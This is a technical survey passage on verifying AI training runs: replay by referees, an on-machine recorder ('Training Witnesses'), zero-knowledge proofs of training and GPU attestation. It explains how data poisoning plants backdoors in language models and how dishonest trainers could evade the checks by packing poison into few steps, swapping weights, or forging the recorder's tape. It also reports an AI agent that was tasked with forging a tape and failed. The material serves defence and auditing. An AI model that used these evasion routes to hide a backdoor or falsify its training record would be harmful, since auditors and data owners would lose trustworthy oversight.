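Once the referee knows the disputed step, each provider lists every operation in it, with hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. If a provider used the wrong operation, the referee can tell by checking the declared model. If the inputs differ, a Merkle proof shows which provider used the correct ones. A provider that slipped in a medical record would fail at this point, before the referee had run any operations. The referee needs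 to run the operation only if the operation and inputs match but the outputs differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

All this depends on honest providers getting identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every GPU, so the providers don't need rounding logs. In tests with 32-bit numbers, it added a lot of time:

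| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

These figures reflect one way of fixing the order of operations on very different chips, and the overhead of determinism on a single type of GPU can be much lower. RepOps works on only one GPU at a time and doesn't yet support the 16-bit formats common in large runs. The client also has to pay for at least two complete runs. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee will still accept one of their results.

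Su and colleagues, whose gradient comparison doesn't require an exact match, avoid the second run by replaying only a sample. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, a random number that nobody could have known earlier selects the stretches to replay. A five-member committee repeats them and votes. In an estimate for fine-tuning about 25 million weights over a million steps, replaying 25 of 500 stretches produced the 14.3% overhead mentioned earlier. Replaying five would reduce the overhead to 3.1% but raise the provider's deposit from about $490 to $2,440.

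By their accounting, recorded rounding would add 4.75 times as much computation and need about 1,150 times as much storage and transmission. But part of the saving comes from checking so little that the committee would have only a 5% chance of selecting any given false stretch.

### A recorder on the trainer's own machine

The easiest place to repeat a step is the machine that has just done it. The GPU and software are the same, so the results can match exactly, and the weights are still in memory, so nobody has to store or send a checkpoint. *Training Witnesses*, which Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma published in September 2026, describes a system based on this. A recorder program runs beside the training program and produces a signed record called a tape. At each step, the following happens:

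1. The recorder notes a summary of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. The trainer performs the step, and the recorder notes the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. The recorder hashes these notes together with the previous entry and a secret, which gives a random-looking number between 0 and 1. If the number is no greater than the check rate p, the recorder will check the step.
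4. To check it, the recorder restores the old state and repeats the declared calculation. It compares the summary of the weights, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. The recorder signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, then derives the next key.

A trainer who fakes a step has to commit to it before learning whether the recorder will check it. The verifier later confirms that the signatures are valid, that each step starts where the previous one ended, that the recorder chose the checks correctly, and that the released weights appear on the tape. This takes one ordinary processor core and a constant amount of memory. The verifier needs the starting weights but doesn't have to see how the training method works.

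Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the recorder multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns, and hashes the smaller result. This is the summary of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Suppose one row of W has four weights and Q has a single column containing 0.5 four times:

```
original row           (2, 4, 6, 8)    0.5 × 20 = 10
one weight changed     (3, 4, 6, 8)    0.5 × 21 = 10.5
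two weights changed    (3, 3, 6, 8)    0.5 × 20 = 10
```

The sketch detects the single change but misses the pair, because the two changes cancel out. In general, if Q has L random columns, the sketch can miss a change to one row only if that change alters at least L + 1 weights in a precisely balanced way.

The recorder also hashes every short run of consecutive tokens in each batch. A news publisher can hash passages from an article and search the tape for those hashes. If the tape is accurate, finding no match shows that those exact passages were not in the training batches. A trainer could try to get around this by writing the data into the training code, so the recorder limits the size of the compiled program. The trainer could also hide the data in the starting weights, and the system relies on the verifier to notice anything suspicious there.

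Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When the system checked 1% of steps, training on two H100 GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system saves memory by copying the optimizer state to the computer's main memory and recovering the old weights, when needed, by subtracting the latest update from the new ones. The largest model used tensor parallelism, which is a harder test than the single-GPU experiments above. But large runs use thousands of GPUs, and coordinating the checks across them may add more overhead.

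### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose the recorder checks each step independently with probability p. It misses one false step with probability 1 − p, and it misses all of k false steps with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

```
P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Number of false steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
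|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of catching a dishonest trainer doesn't depend on the length of the run. At a 1% check rate, 300 false steps are as likely to be caught in a run of a million steps as in a run of 1,000. The trainer can therefore greatly reduce the risk by falsifying fewer steps, but not by hiding the same number in a longer run.

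The formula also assumes that a false step always fails when the recorder checks it. Liu and Sharma's proof doesn't guarantee this for changes that cancel out in the sketch. If the optimizer state also appears correct, only the check of one randomly chosen weight can reveal such a change. If the change affects half of all the weights, the chance of detection at a 1% check rate falls to 0.5%. If it affects 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance is close to zero.

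The claim that the sketch catches hidden changes therefore rests on experiments. Q is visible on the tape, so an attacker can design changes around it. Liu and Sharma took a 100-million-weight model and tried to alter its predictions on chosen texts without disturbing the sketch. In one version, they allowed only changes in directions that the sketch should ignore. In their results, the sketch detected every altered model, using a threshold of about one part in 100,000. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and attacks designed by the people who built the defence.

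### When the poison sits in a few steps

Planting a backdoor takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents that taught each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest and the documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Attacks with 100 documents failed.

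They scattered the documents at random. If a dishonest trainer did the same and declared clean batches instead, the documents could fall into as many as 250 steps, and checking 1% of steps would then have a 92% chance of catching at least one. This fits the results in *Training Witnesses*, where the system detected added, removed and swapped text almost every time once there was enough of it to poison a model. But those tests also spread the changes evenly through the run.

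A trainer who controls the batches can pack the documents into fewer of them. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, so a single batch of 4 million tokens could hold them all. The chance of catching them would be 39% if they were spread over 50 steps, 10% over ten steps, and 1% in one step.

It isn't clear that such a concentrated attack would work. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and tried packing the poisoned examples more densely into training batches. The denser the batches, the more poisoned examples the model needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, but they haven't tested this directly. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the backdoor.

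A dishonest trainer can partly compensate by using more documents and placing them near the end of the run. Nobody has measured how few steps would be enough. If 25 were enough, the recorder would have to check about 11% of steps to have a 95% chance of catching the attack. If five were enough, the recorder would have to check about 45%, which would remove much of the advantage over repeating the whole run.

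Instead of poisoning the recorded run, the trainer could train a model on medical records elsewhere, load its weights during one step of the recorded run, and train honestly from there. Only one step would be false, so checking 1% of steps would miss the swap 99% of the time. The weights would jump sharply, but the tape contains only hashes of the sketches, so the verifier couldn't see how far they had moved. To catch this, the recorder could note how far the weights move at each step, and the verifier could always check the largest movements, as in Jia and colleagues' protocol.

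### Whether the trainer can forge the tape

All these probabilities assume that the recorder works correctly on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume that it runs in a system that produces a cryptographic proof of each of its calculations. To save time, the version they tested instead relies on an obfuscated program, which hides its keys and inner workings in deliberately confusing code. They state that they assume the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the tape.

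If that assumption fails, the check rate no longer matters. A trainer who extracts the keys can sign a tape for a run that never happened. Even a trainer who learns only how the recorder selects steps could try different false steps until they found one that the recorder wouldn't check.

The recorder also runs in the same Python interpreter as the trainer's own software, so the trainer could try to alter the recorder's functions while they are in use. To prevent this, the recorder repeatedly compares its functions with stored fingerprints and rejects several risky operations. Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort".

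They also asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid tape for a model trained on undeclared data. It worked for eight hours without success. They call this a minimal exercise and say they did not do a full professional security audit. The agent's failure shows that the attack isn't trivial, but a company with a valuable secret could have a team of specialists work on it for several months.

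Such a company would also have administrator rights on its own cluster, whereas the system's threat model gives the trainer only the powers of an ordinary user. The company might be able to pause the recorder, copy its memory, and submit a false step to the copy on a disconnected machine. If the copy selected that step for checking, the company could submit an honest step to the real recorder and try again later. It wouldn't need to decode the obfuscated program to do this.

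A live verifier could defeat that attack by choosing which steps to check after receiving each entry, since a copy couldn't predict the choice. The tape already streams to the verifier during training, so this seems feasible. But the recorder would still perform the checks on the trainer's machine, and a trainer who had taken control of the recorder could report that every check had passed. Preventing this would require either the slower cryptographic version or trusted hardware that protects the recorder from the machine's owner.

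The assumption is more reasonable for the public leaderboard Liu and Sharma have in mind, where researchers can show that they trained their models as claimed. Few researchers would spend months breaking an obfuscated program to improve their ranking. A company facing lawsuits over medical records would have a much stronger reason to try.

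## Cryptographic proofs that training was done as declared

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a verifier check the trainer's claims without seeing the data or repeating any training. Unlike a recorder on the trainer's own machine, the proof doesn't need protection from the trainer, because even a trainer with full control of the hardware has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. However, making such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so existing systems cover only small models or limited parts of the work on large ones.

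### The statement to prove

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, set out what a complete proof has to establish. In simplified form:

```
public     hash of the starting weights
           hash of the training rules and settings
           Merkle root of the dataset
           hash of the final weights
private    the data, the batches, the intermediate values,
           the optimizer state at every step

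claim      private values exist that fit the public hashes, and
           applying the rules to the starting weights, batch by
           batch, gives the final weights
```

A useful proof system needs three properties. Completeness means a company that trained as declared can always produce a proof the verifier accepts. Soundness means a company that didn't train as declared has only a negligible chance of producing such a proof. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the private values except that the claim is true.

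The proof usually doesn't hide the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking procedure essentially encodes the method, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

A proof of every training step would show that each batch came from the committed dataset, so the company couldn't add medical records at a single step, as it can when a verifier replays only a sample. But the company could still include the records in the dataset before committing to it, and the zero-knowledge proof would then hide them from the verifier. To rule this out, the verifier would need a separate proof about the dataset's contents.

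### What one step involves

In a simple example, a model has a single weight and predicts a number by multiplying its input by that weight. The weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 5. The learning rate is 0.1, and the optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, which starts at zero.

```
forward pass     prediction  =  2 × 3              =  6
                 error       =  6 - 5              =  1
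backward pass    gradient    =  2 × 1 × 3          =  6
optimizer        average     =  0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6  =  0.6
                 new weight  =  2 - 0.1 × 0.6      =  1.94
```

The proof system turns each line into an equation, and the trainer proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Leaving out any equation would let the trainer cheat. Without the one for the backward pass, for example, the trainer could claim a gradient of 600 and get a new weight of −4, and without the one for the running average, it could make up the average.

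A real training step has far more equations, and the trainer must account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

### Why proofs use different arithmetic

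Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the whole numbers below some prime, where results wrap around. With the prime 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Nothing needs rounding, so the order in which numbers are added doesn't matter.

This exactness makes it possible to check a large calculation with a small one. Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication. To check a claimed product of two matrices, A and B, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers, r, and multiply it through in two ways:

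```
A =  1  2     B =  5  6     claimed product =  19  22     r =  1
     3  4          7  8                        43  50          2

B × r  =  (17, 23)     then A × (17, 23)  =  (63, 143)
claimed product × r                       =  (63, 143)
```

If the trainer had written 23 instead of 22, the second result would have started with 65. This method, called Freivalds' algorithm, never multiplies two full matrices, so it saves much computation when they are large. Many proofs of neural networks use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of questions and answers.

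The two routes in the example would round differently with the floating-point numbers that GPUs use, so the check could reject an honestly computed result. Trainers therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, in which 0.125 might become the whole number 125 with an agreed scale of 1,000. They use a table to look up values of functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials.

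The proof then covers the fixed-point calculation, which isn't the one a GPU would normally perform. A trainer could resolve this mismatch by training and releasing the fixed-point model. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, doing so raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. Their system also accepts small approximation errors in each update. As in replay, a dishonest trainer may be able to exploit this tolerance, and Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee.

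GPUs are also poorly suited to finite-field arithmetic. AI chips are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but these proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits.

### From logistic regression to fine-tuning

In 2023, Garg and colleagues demonstrated a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 weights. The same year, *zkDL* introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. It gave an exact proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and for the corresponding part of the backward pass. It also let the prover combine layers and steps instead of following the order of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the scale of *zkDL* at tens of millions of weights.

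Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves complete training steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each step takes almost 15 minutes to prove, so proving a run of 100,000 steps one at a time would take 2.8 years. Two other systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, reduce the work by proving only randomly selected parts of the training.

Proofs for larger models became practical with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a typical LoRA addition to it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The proof has to cover updates only to the added entries, but it must still cover the calculations that use the frozen weights.

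VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues, proves one such step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Making the proof takes two to four minutes on an A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues, who include a VeriLoRA author, found that checking a proof took 14–31% as long as making it. A verifier who had the data and weights could therefore repeat the step much faster than they could check the proof, so the proof's advantage is that it keeps the data and weights private.

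Akgül and colleagues' system greatly reduces the work of checking by combining proofs. It merges the proofs of two training steps into one that shows both are valid, and keeps merging until a single proof covers the whole run. Checking that proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Training on their main English dataset would take about 3,000 steps, and proving those in sequence would take 14 to 26 hours. Xia and colleagues' comparison lists the size of the system's base model as not reported, so this speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

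| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 350 MB | A declared algorithm produced the model from committed data |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB | Each step followed the declared procedure |
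| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step | – | One LoRA step was correct |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for the run | Every LoRA step used committed data and declared settings |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds in total | 17–20 MiB | The final weights reach a stated score |

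The times come from different hardware and different kinds of proof, so comparing them doesn't show which system is faster. The two LoRA systems prove nothing about the long training run that produced the base model.

### Proofs about the final weights

The last system in the table avoids the cost of proving each step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, ask only what the finished model can do:

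1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error on text.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights give the stated result.

Because the trainer commits first, it can't tune the model to the test. The proof covers a forward pass but no backward pass or optimizer, so proving takes just as long whether training took ten steps or ten million. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds. The estimate is uncertain because Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on made-up data and added up the results.

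Such a proof could support a claim that a model has learned biomedical language. In published results, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a large enough change for the test to detect. But the proof wouldn't show which biomedical texts the trainer used, or whether the trainer had just downloaded the weights, because models with entirely different histories could pass the same test.

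For some simple models, a proof about the end point can say more about the data. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights for any dataset. The gradient is zero there, and its size elsewhere limits how far away the best weights can be:

```
distance from the best weights  ≤  size of gradient / μ
```

Here μ is a positive number that describes how sharply the error curves upwards, and the penalty guarantees a minimum value for it. If the gradient is 0.001 and μ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones. A trainer could prove this for the committed dataset without proving any training steps. The weights would be almost the same as those from honest training on that data, no matter how the trainer found them. Large neural networks have no such unique solution, so the shortcut doesn't work for them.

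Proofs of a model's replies have reached much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which committed model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. On one H100 GPU, it handled about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took 17 seconds to check. Making proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. FlashProve uses a whole-number version of the model, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched that version's top choice at every position. FlashProve could help a customer confirm that a service runs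 the model an auditor examined, but it does not prove anything about how that model was trained.

### A design for large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the actual floating-point calculations of a large run, but only at randomly chosen points. Their design has five stages:

1. **Commitment.** Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. The description includes the model's architecture, number formats and data order, and it stays private.
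2. **First proof.** The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one complete step on them and proves that it followed the description. The trainer can't prepare this step in advance, because the choice comes after the commitment.
3. **Hashes during training.** At every step, the trainer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The trainer adds the resulting Merkle roots to a public hash chain.
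4. **Network observations.** A device that the verifier controls, or at least trusts, hashes the traffic between the trainer's machines. Otherwise the trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
5. **Challenges.** The verifier signs the latest part of the chain so that the trainer can't change it, then chooses a step and some values to check. The trainer repeats the calculation from stored weights and proves that the values fit the hashes, the network record and the declared operations.

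To answer recent challenges quickly, the trainer keeps the weights from the last 100 steps. For Llama 3.1 405B, that takes 81 TB.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly. It still uses a finite field, but it splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and describes the GPU's rounding with equations. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Different types of GPU add and round differently, so each type currently needs its own equations.

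Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work when the proof describes the rounding exactly, so the verifier checks random entries in each matrix instead. At the proving speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving every entry of one large matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about 14 hours, while proving 4,605 entries would take about seven seconds. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, that sample has at most about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing them all. The chance rises to 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to above 99% if one in a million is wrong.

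### What the estimates cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run:

| Item | Estimated addition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Expected from an improved kernel; an existing approach adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
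| Answering challenges | 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

Baker and colleagues (2025) had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs of training have an overhead of about 500,000-fold, so a 67-day run would take about 92,000 years to prove on the same machines. The newer design has a lower overhead in large part because it proves much less. A proof of one full step, which checks only samples of each calculation, would cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

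Even $14,000 may be too low, because the calculation assumes 2,048 tokens of text. A batch of 4 million tokens contains about 2,000 portions of that size, and the trainer has to add up the gradients from all of them.

Sampling works well against a trainer who cheats on a large scale. Suppose a company trains on twice as much data as it declared, so as to appear to stay below a legal limit on computing. Checking the inputs at seven random steps would give a 99% chance of catching it. For the same chance, the verifier would need 49 checks if the company used 10% extra data, and about 460 if it used 1% extra. The trainer can also commit to a limit on total computing, and the proof of each step then updates a running count. Neither measure would reveal a separate run on machines outside the observed network.

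A brief deviation is much harder to catch. Under the 0.33% budget, the verifier makes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or a few layers, and ten checks of full steps. If the company loaded weights from a secret medical run during one step out of 100,000, the ten full checks would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering that step. The chance that a check of any kind would fall on that step is only about 10%, and most checks examine just one operation.

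Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. That estimate depends on progress with 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They suggest starting with a model of only a million weights, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle at that scale.

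Hardware faults are another problem. By one estimate, chips could silently produce between 100 and 1,000 wrong results during a run of this size. An honest trainer could fail a challenge because of one of these errors, and a dishonest trainer could blame a deliberate change on a fault.

The design also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 select which subnetworks to use as they run, so the trainer would have to commit to each selection and prove it. To cover reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to show how the model generated its own training text and how the trainer scored it.

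## How a GPU attests the code it runs

Trusted hardware gives weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof but requires far less computation. The training program runs with ordinary GPU arithmetic inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter its contents. The chips sign a report on the software that started there. A verifier can accept the report without repeating any training, but must trust the companies that made the chips.

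### Starting the processor and the GPU

Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so engineers can use their existing training software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines, never holds.

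NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100's generation of chips. The GPU's confidential mode works only together with a protected virtual machine. Because NVIDIA has published few details, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process by modifying the open-source drivers, intercepting messages and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. On a server with TDX and one H100, the sequence is roughly this:

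1. The hypervisor creates the virtual machine, and Intel's TDX software hashes what it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Its security processors check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before running it.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys to protect the data and commands that pass between them. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading the GPU's protected memory.
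4. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration. The signing key depends on a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip and on the firmware the chip has loaded.
5. A verifier program follows five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't substitute another. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
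6. The processor produces a signed report on the virtual machine, which an outside verifier checks against Intel's certificates and the expected measurement.
7. If both reports pass, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start the job.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the same two reports on the newer B200, where the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. A data owner such as the news publisher could similarly deliver its archive encrypted and send the key only to a virtual machine that has passed the checks. Any other program the company ran would have only the encrypted files.

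The verifier program in step 5 runs inside the virtual machine, so an outsider who sees only the processor's report has to either know that the measured software checks the GPU or ask for the GPU's report as well.

Encrypting the traffic takes time. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran a server that repeatedly swapped language models on and off one H100. The server handled 45–70% more requests without confidential mode. Most of the difference came from loading models, which a training job does much less often.

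### Adding the training to the report

The hardware reports cover only the software and the chips, so the measured program has to hash its inputs, train the model, hash the final weights and tie these hashes to the reports.

*PAL*M* does this with TDX and an H100. The processor's report has a field for data from the program, and *PAL*M* uses this field for its measurements of the operation, the inputs and the outputs. These measurements include the GPU's report, so the trainer can't later replace it with a report from another machine. A separate Intel enclave then confirms that nobody altered the processor's report on the way, and signs it.

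The program must also hash the data at the right moment. The disk is outside the protected area, so a dishonest trainer could let the program hash a clean file and then swap the file before training starts. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory, where the trainer can't change it.

Large text datasets don't fit in protected memory, and training programs often read their records from disk in random order. *PAL*M* therefore measures each record when the program uses it and combines the results in a multiset hash, which comes out the same in any order. A toy version could simply add the hashes:

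```
records read as A, B, C     14 + 52 + 31  =  97
records read as C, A, B     31 + 14 + 52  =  97
```

The result commits the trainer to a collection of records but not to their order. A verifier who worries that the trainer chose a harmful order would also need the random seed and the code that used it.

A program can sign many records after requesting only one hardware report. It creates a key pair inside the protected area, puts the hash of the public key in the report, and signs each record with the private key. Duddu and colleagues compared this method with requesting a new report for each prediction. A hardware report took 23 to 32 milliseconds, and a signature with the program's own key took less than 5. The same key could sign every checkpoint in a training run.

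A certificate for the company's model might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 8842... | An auditor supplied this random number for the run, so the report isn't an old one |
| Processor report: TDX software | 5d10... | The hash matches Intel's reference value |
| Processor report: virtual machine | a7e2... | The hash matches software that someone the verifier trusts has read |
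| Processor report: program's key | 77b1... | This key signed the training fields below |
| GPU report | H100, confidential mode, firmware e09b... | NVIDIA's certificates are valid and the firmware matches its reference value |
| Code and settings | 7be1... | The hash matches the declared training code and configuration |
| Starting weights | 51aa... | The hash matches a base model with a certificate of its own |
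| Training data | c02d... | The hash matches data that an auditor has inspected |
| Final weights | 9f3c... | The hash matches the model the user downloaded |
| Signatures | Keys certified by Intel and NVIDIA, and key 77b1... | All three signatures are valid |

If the measured program trains only on data it has hashed, the company can't train on its medical folder and leave it off the list. As with AIBoMGen, the starting weights need their own certificate, because the company could have already trained them on the folder.

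### Four systems and their boundaries

Mithril Security, a start-up, built AICert with the Future of Life Institute and presented it in July 2024. It covers fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud and relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. A TPM has registers that software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice:

```
new value  =  H( old value, new measurement )
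```

As the server starts, the TPM records each layer of software, from the firmware to the operating system. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert then adds the hashes of the training inputs to register 14, the outputs to register 8 and its own server's certificate to register 15. A signed report covers all the registers.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that AICert's verification tool checks the startup software automatically, but users must compare the contents of registers 8, 14 and 15 themselves. The certificate also includes the amount of computing the run used, but this figure comes from the training software and is only as reliable as that software.

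A TPM records what a machine has loaded but doesn't isolate the job or encrypt its memory. Cloud companies usually offer a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the chip, according to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*. AICert therefore has to trust the cloud provider, and its GPU is not inside a protected boundary. AICert's developers named support for Azure's confidential GPUs as their next step. Trusting the provider may be reasonable for a small firm that rents a server from Microsoft. But a company that trains on its own cluster would be its own provider, so the certificate would depend on trusting the company it is supposed to check.

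Mithril Security advertises that AICert does not slow training, but gives no measurement, and it warns against using AICert in production. The Future of Life Institute adds that the system accepts only data publicly available online, and that no third party had audited it.

Laminator runs entirely inside an SGX enclave on the processor, without a GPU. A verifier keeps a list of approved enclave measurements and the claims each enclave may certify, so an enclave approved for evaluating accuracy can't issue a certificate about training. Duddu and colleagues tested training on models with up to 14.7 million weights. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to the training time inside SGX, and at most 0.01% for all but the smallest dataset.

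These percentages are low partly because the jobs were slow. A text classifier with about 2 million weights took more than 59 hours to train for five epochs on 37,500 film reviews, while hashing and attestation took about an eighth of a second. Duddu and colleagues planned to add support for the H100.

Intel's Atlas protects each stage of development with TDX and stores its records in a transparency log. Before a stage starts, Atlas checks the inputs against known hashes. Afterwards it signs a record of the result that includes hashes of the input records, so a verifier can trace a model back through its earlier stages. This would help with the company's suspicious base model, as long as the verifier refused starting weights without a record.

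In the Atlas paper, Spoczynski and colleagues describe attestation for GPUs as a remaining difficulty. If a job in Atlas used an ordinary GPU, someone who controlled the server might alter the weights in the GPU's memory. The program would then hash the altered weights and sign a valid certificate for them.

| System | Protection | GPU inside the boundary? | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | Virtual TPM on a cloud server | No | None published |
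| Laminator | Intel SGX | No, it trains on the processor alone | Up to 0.32%, compared with the same job in SGX |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | No | Under 8% in preliminary tests |
| *PAL*M* | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Yes | Under 11% for common operations |

The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Laminator's figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself, and *PAL*M* likewise sets its efficiency goal relative to a job that already runs confidentially. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, put the overhead of confidential mode itself at about 10–13% for 16-bit training on eight GPUs.

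*PAL*M* is the only one of the four that covers the chip where a large model would train. The paper also checks the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. This check supports the design of the messages, but it relies on the assumption that the hardware works as its makers describe.

### Chip makers, firmware and reference values

Every certificate chain ends with a manufacturer. If Intel or NVIDIA, by mistake or under government pressure, certified a key that didn't belong to a genuine chip, whoever held the key could sign false reports. The verifier also depends on NVIDIA to announce when a key is no longer safe.

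Outsiders can't fully inspect the GPU's firmware, because most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's main register area from the host. In confidential mode, only 1,042 positions returned values, and NVIDIA has not publicly documented what all of them do.

Gu and colleagues also examined the messages that the driver uses to manage the GPU. The commands were encrypted, but much of the information about their place in the queue was not. An attacker who controls the server could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. It isn't clear that anyone could falsify a training run this way, because these messages manage the GPU's resources and don't carry the training calculations. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the rest of the queue information.

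When firmware matches a reference value, the verifier knows that the manufacturer approved that version, but the version may still have flaws. Gu and colleagues list several published weaknesses in both SEV-SNP and TDX, which the manufacturers have to fix with updates. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can also undermine the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine controls the GPU.

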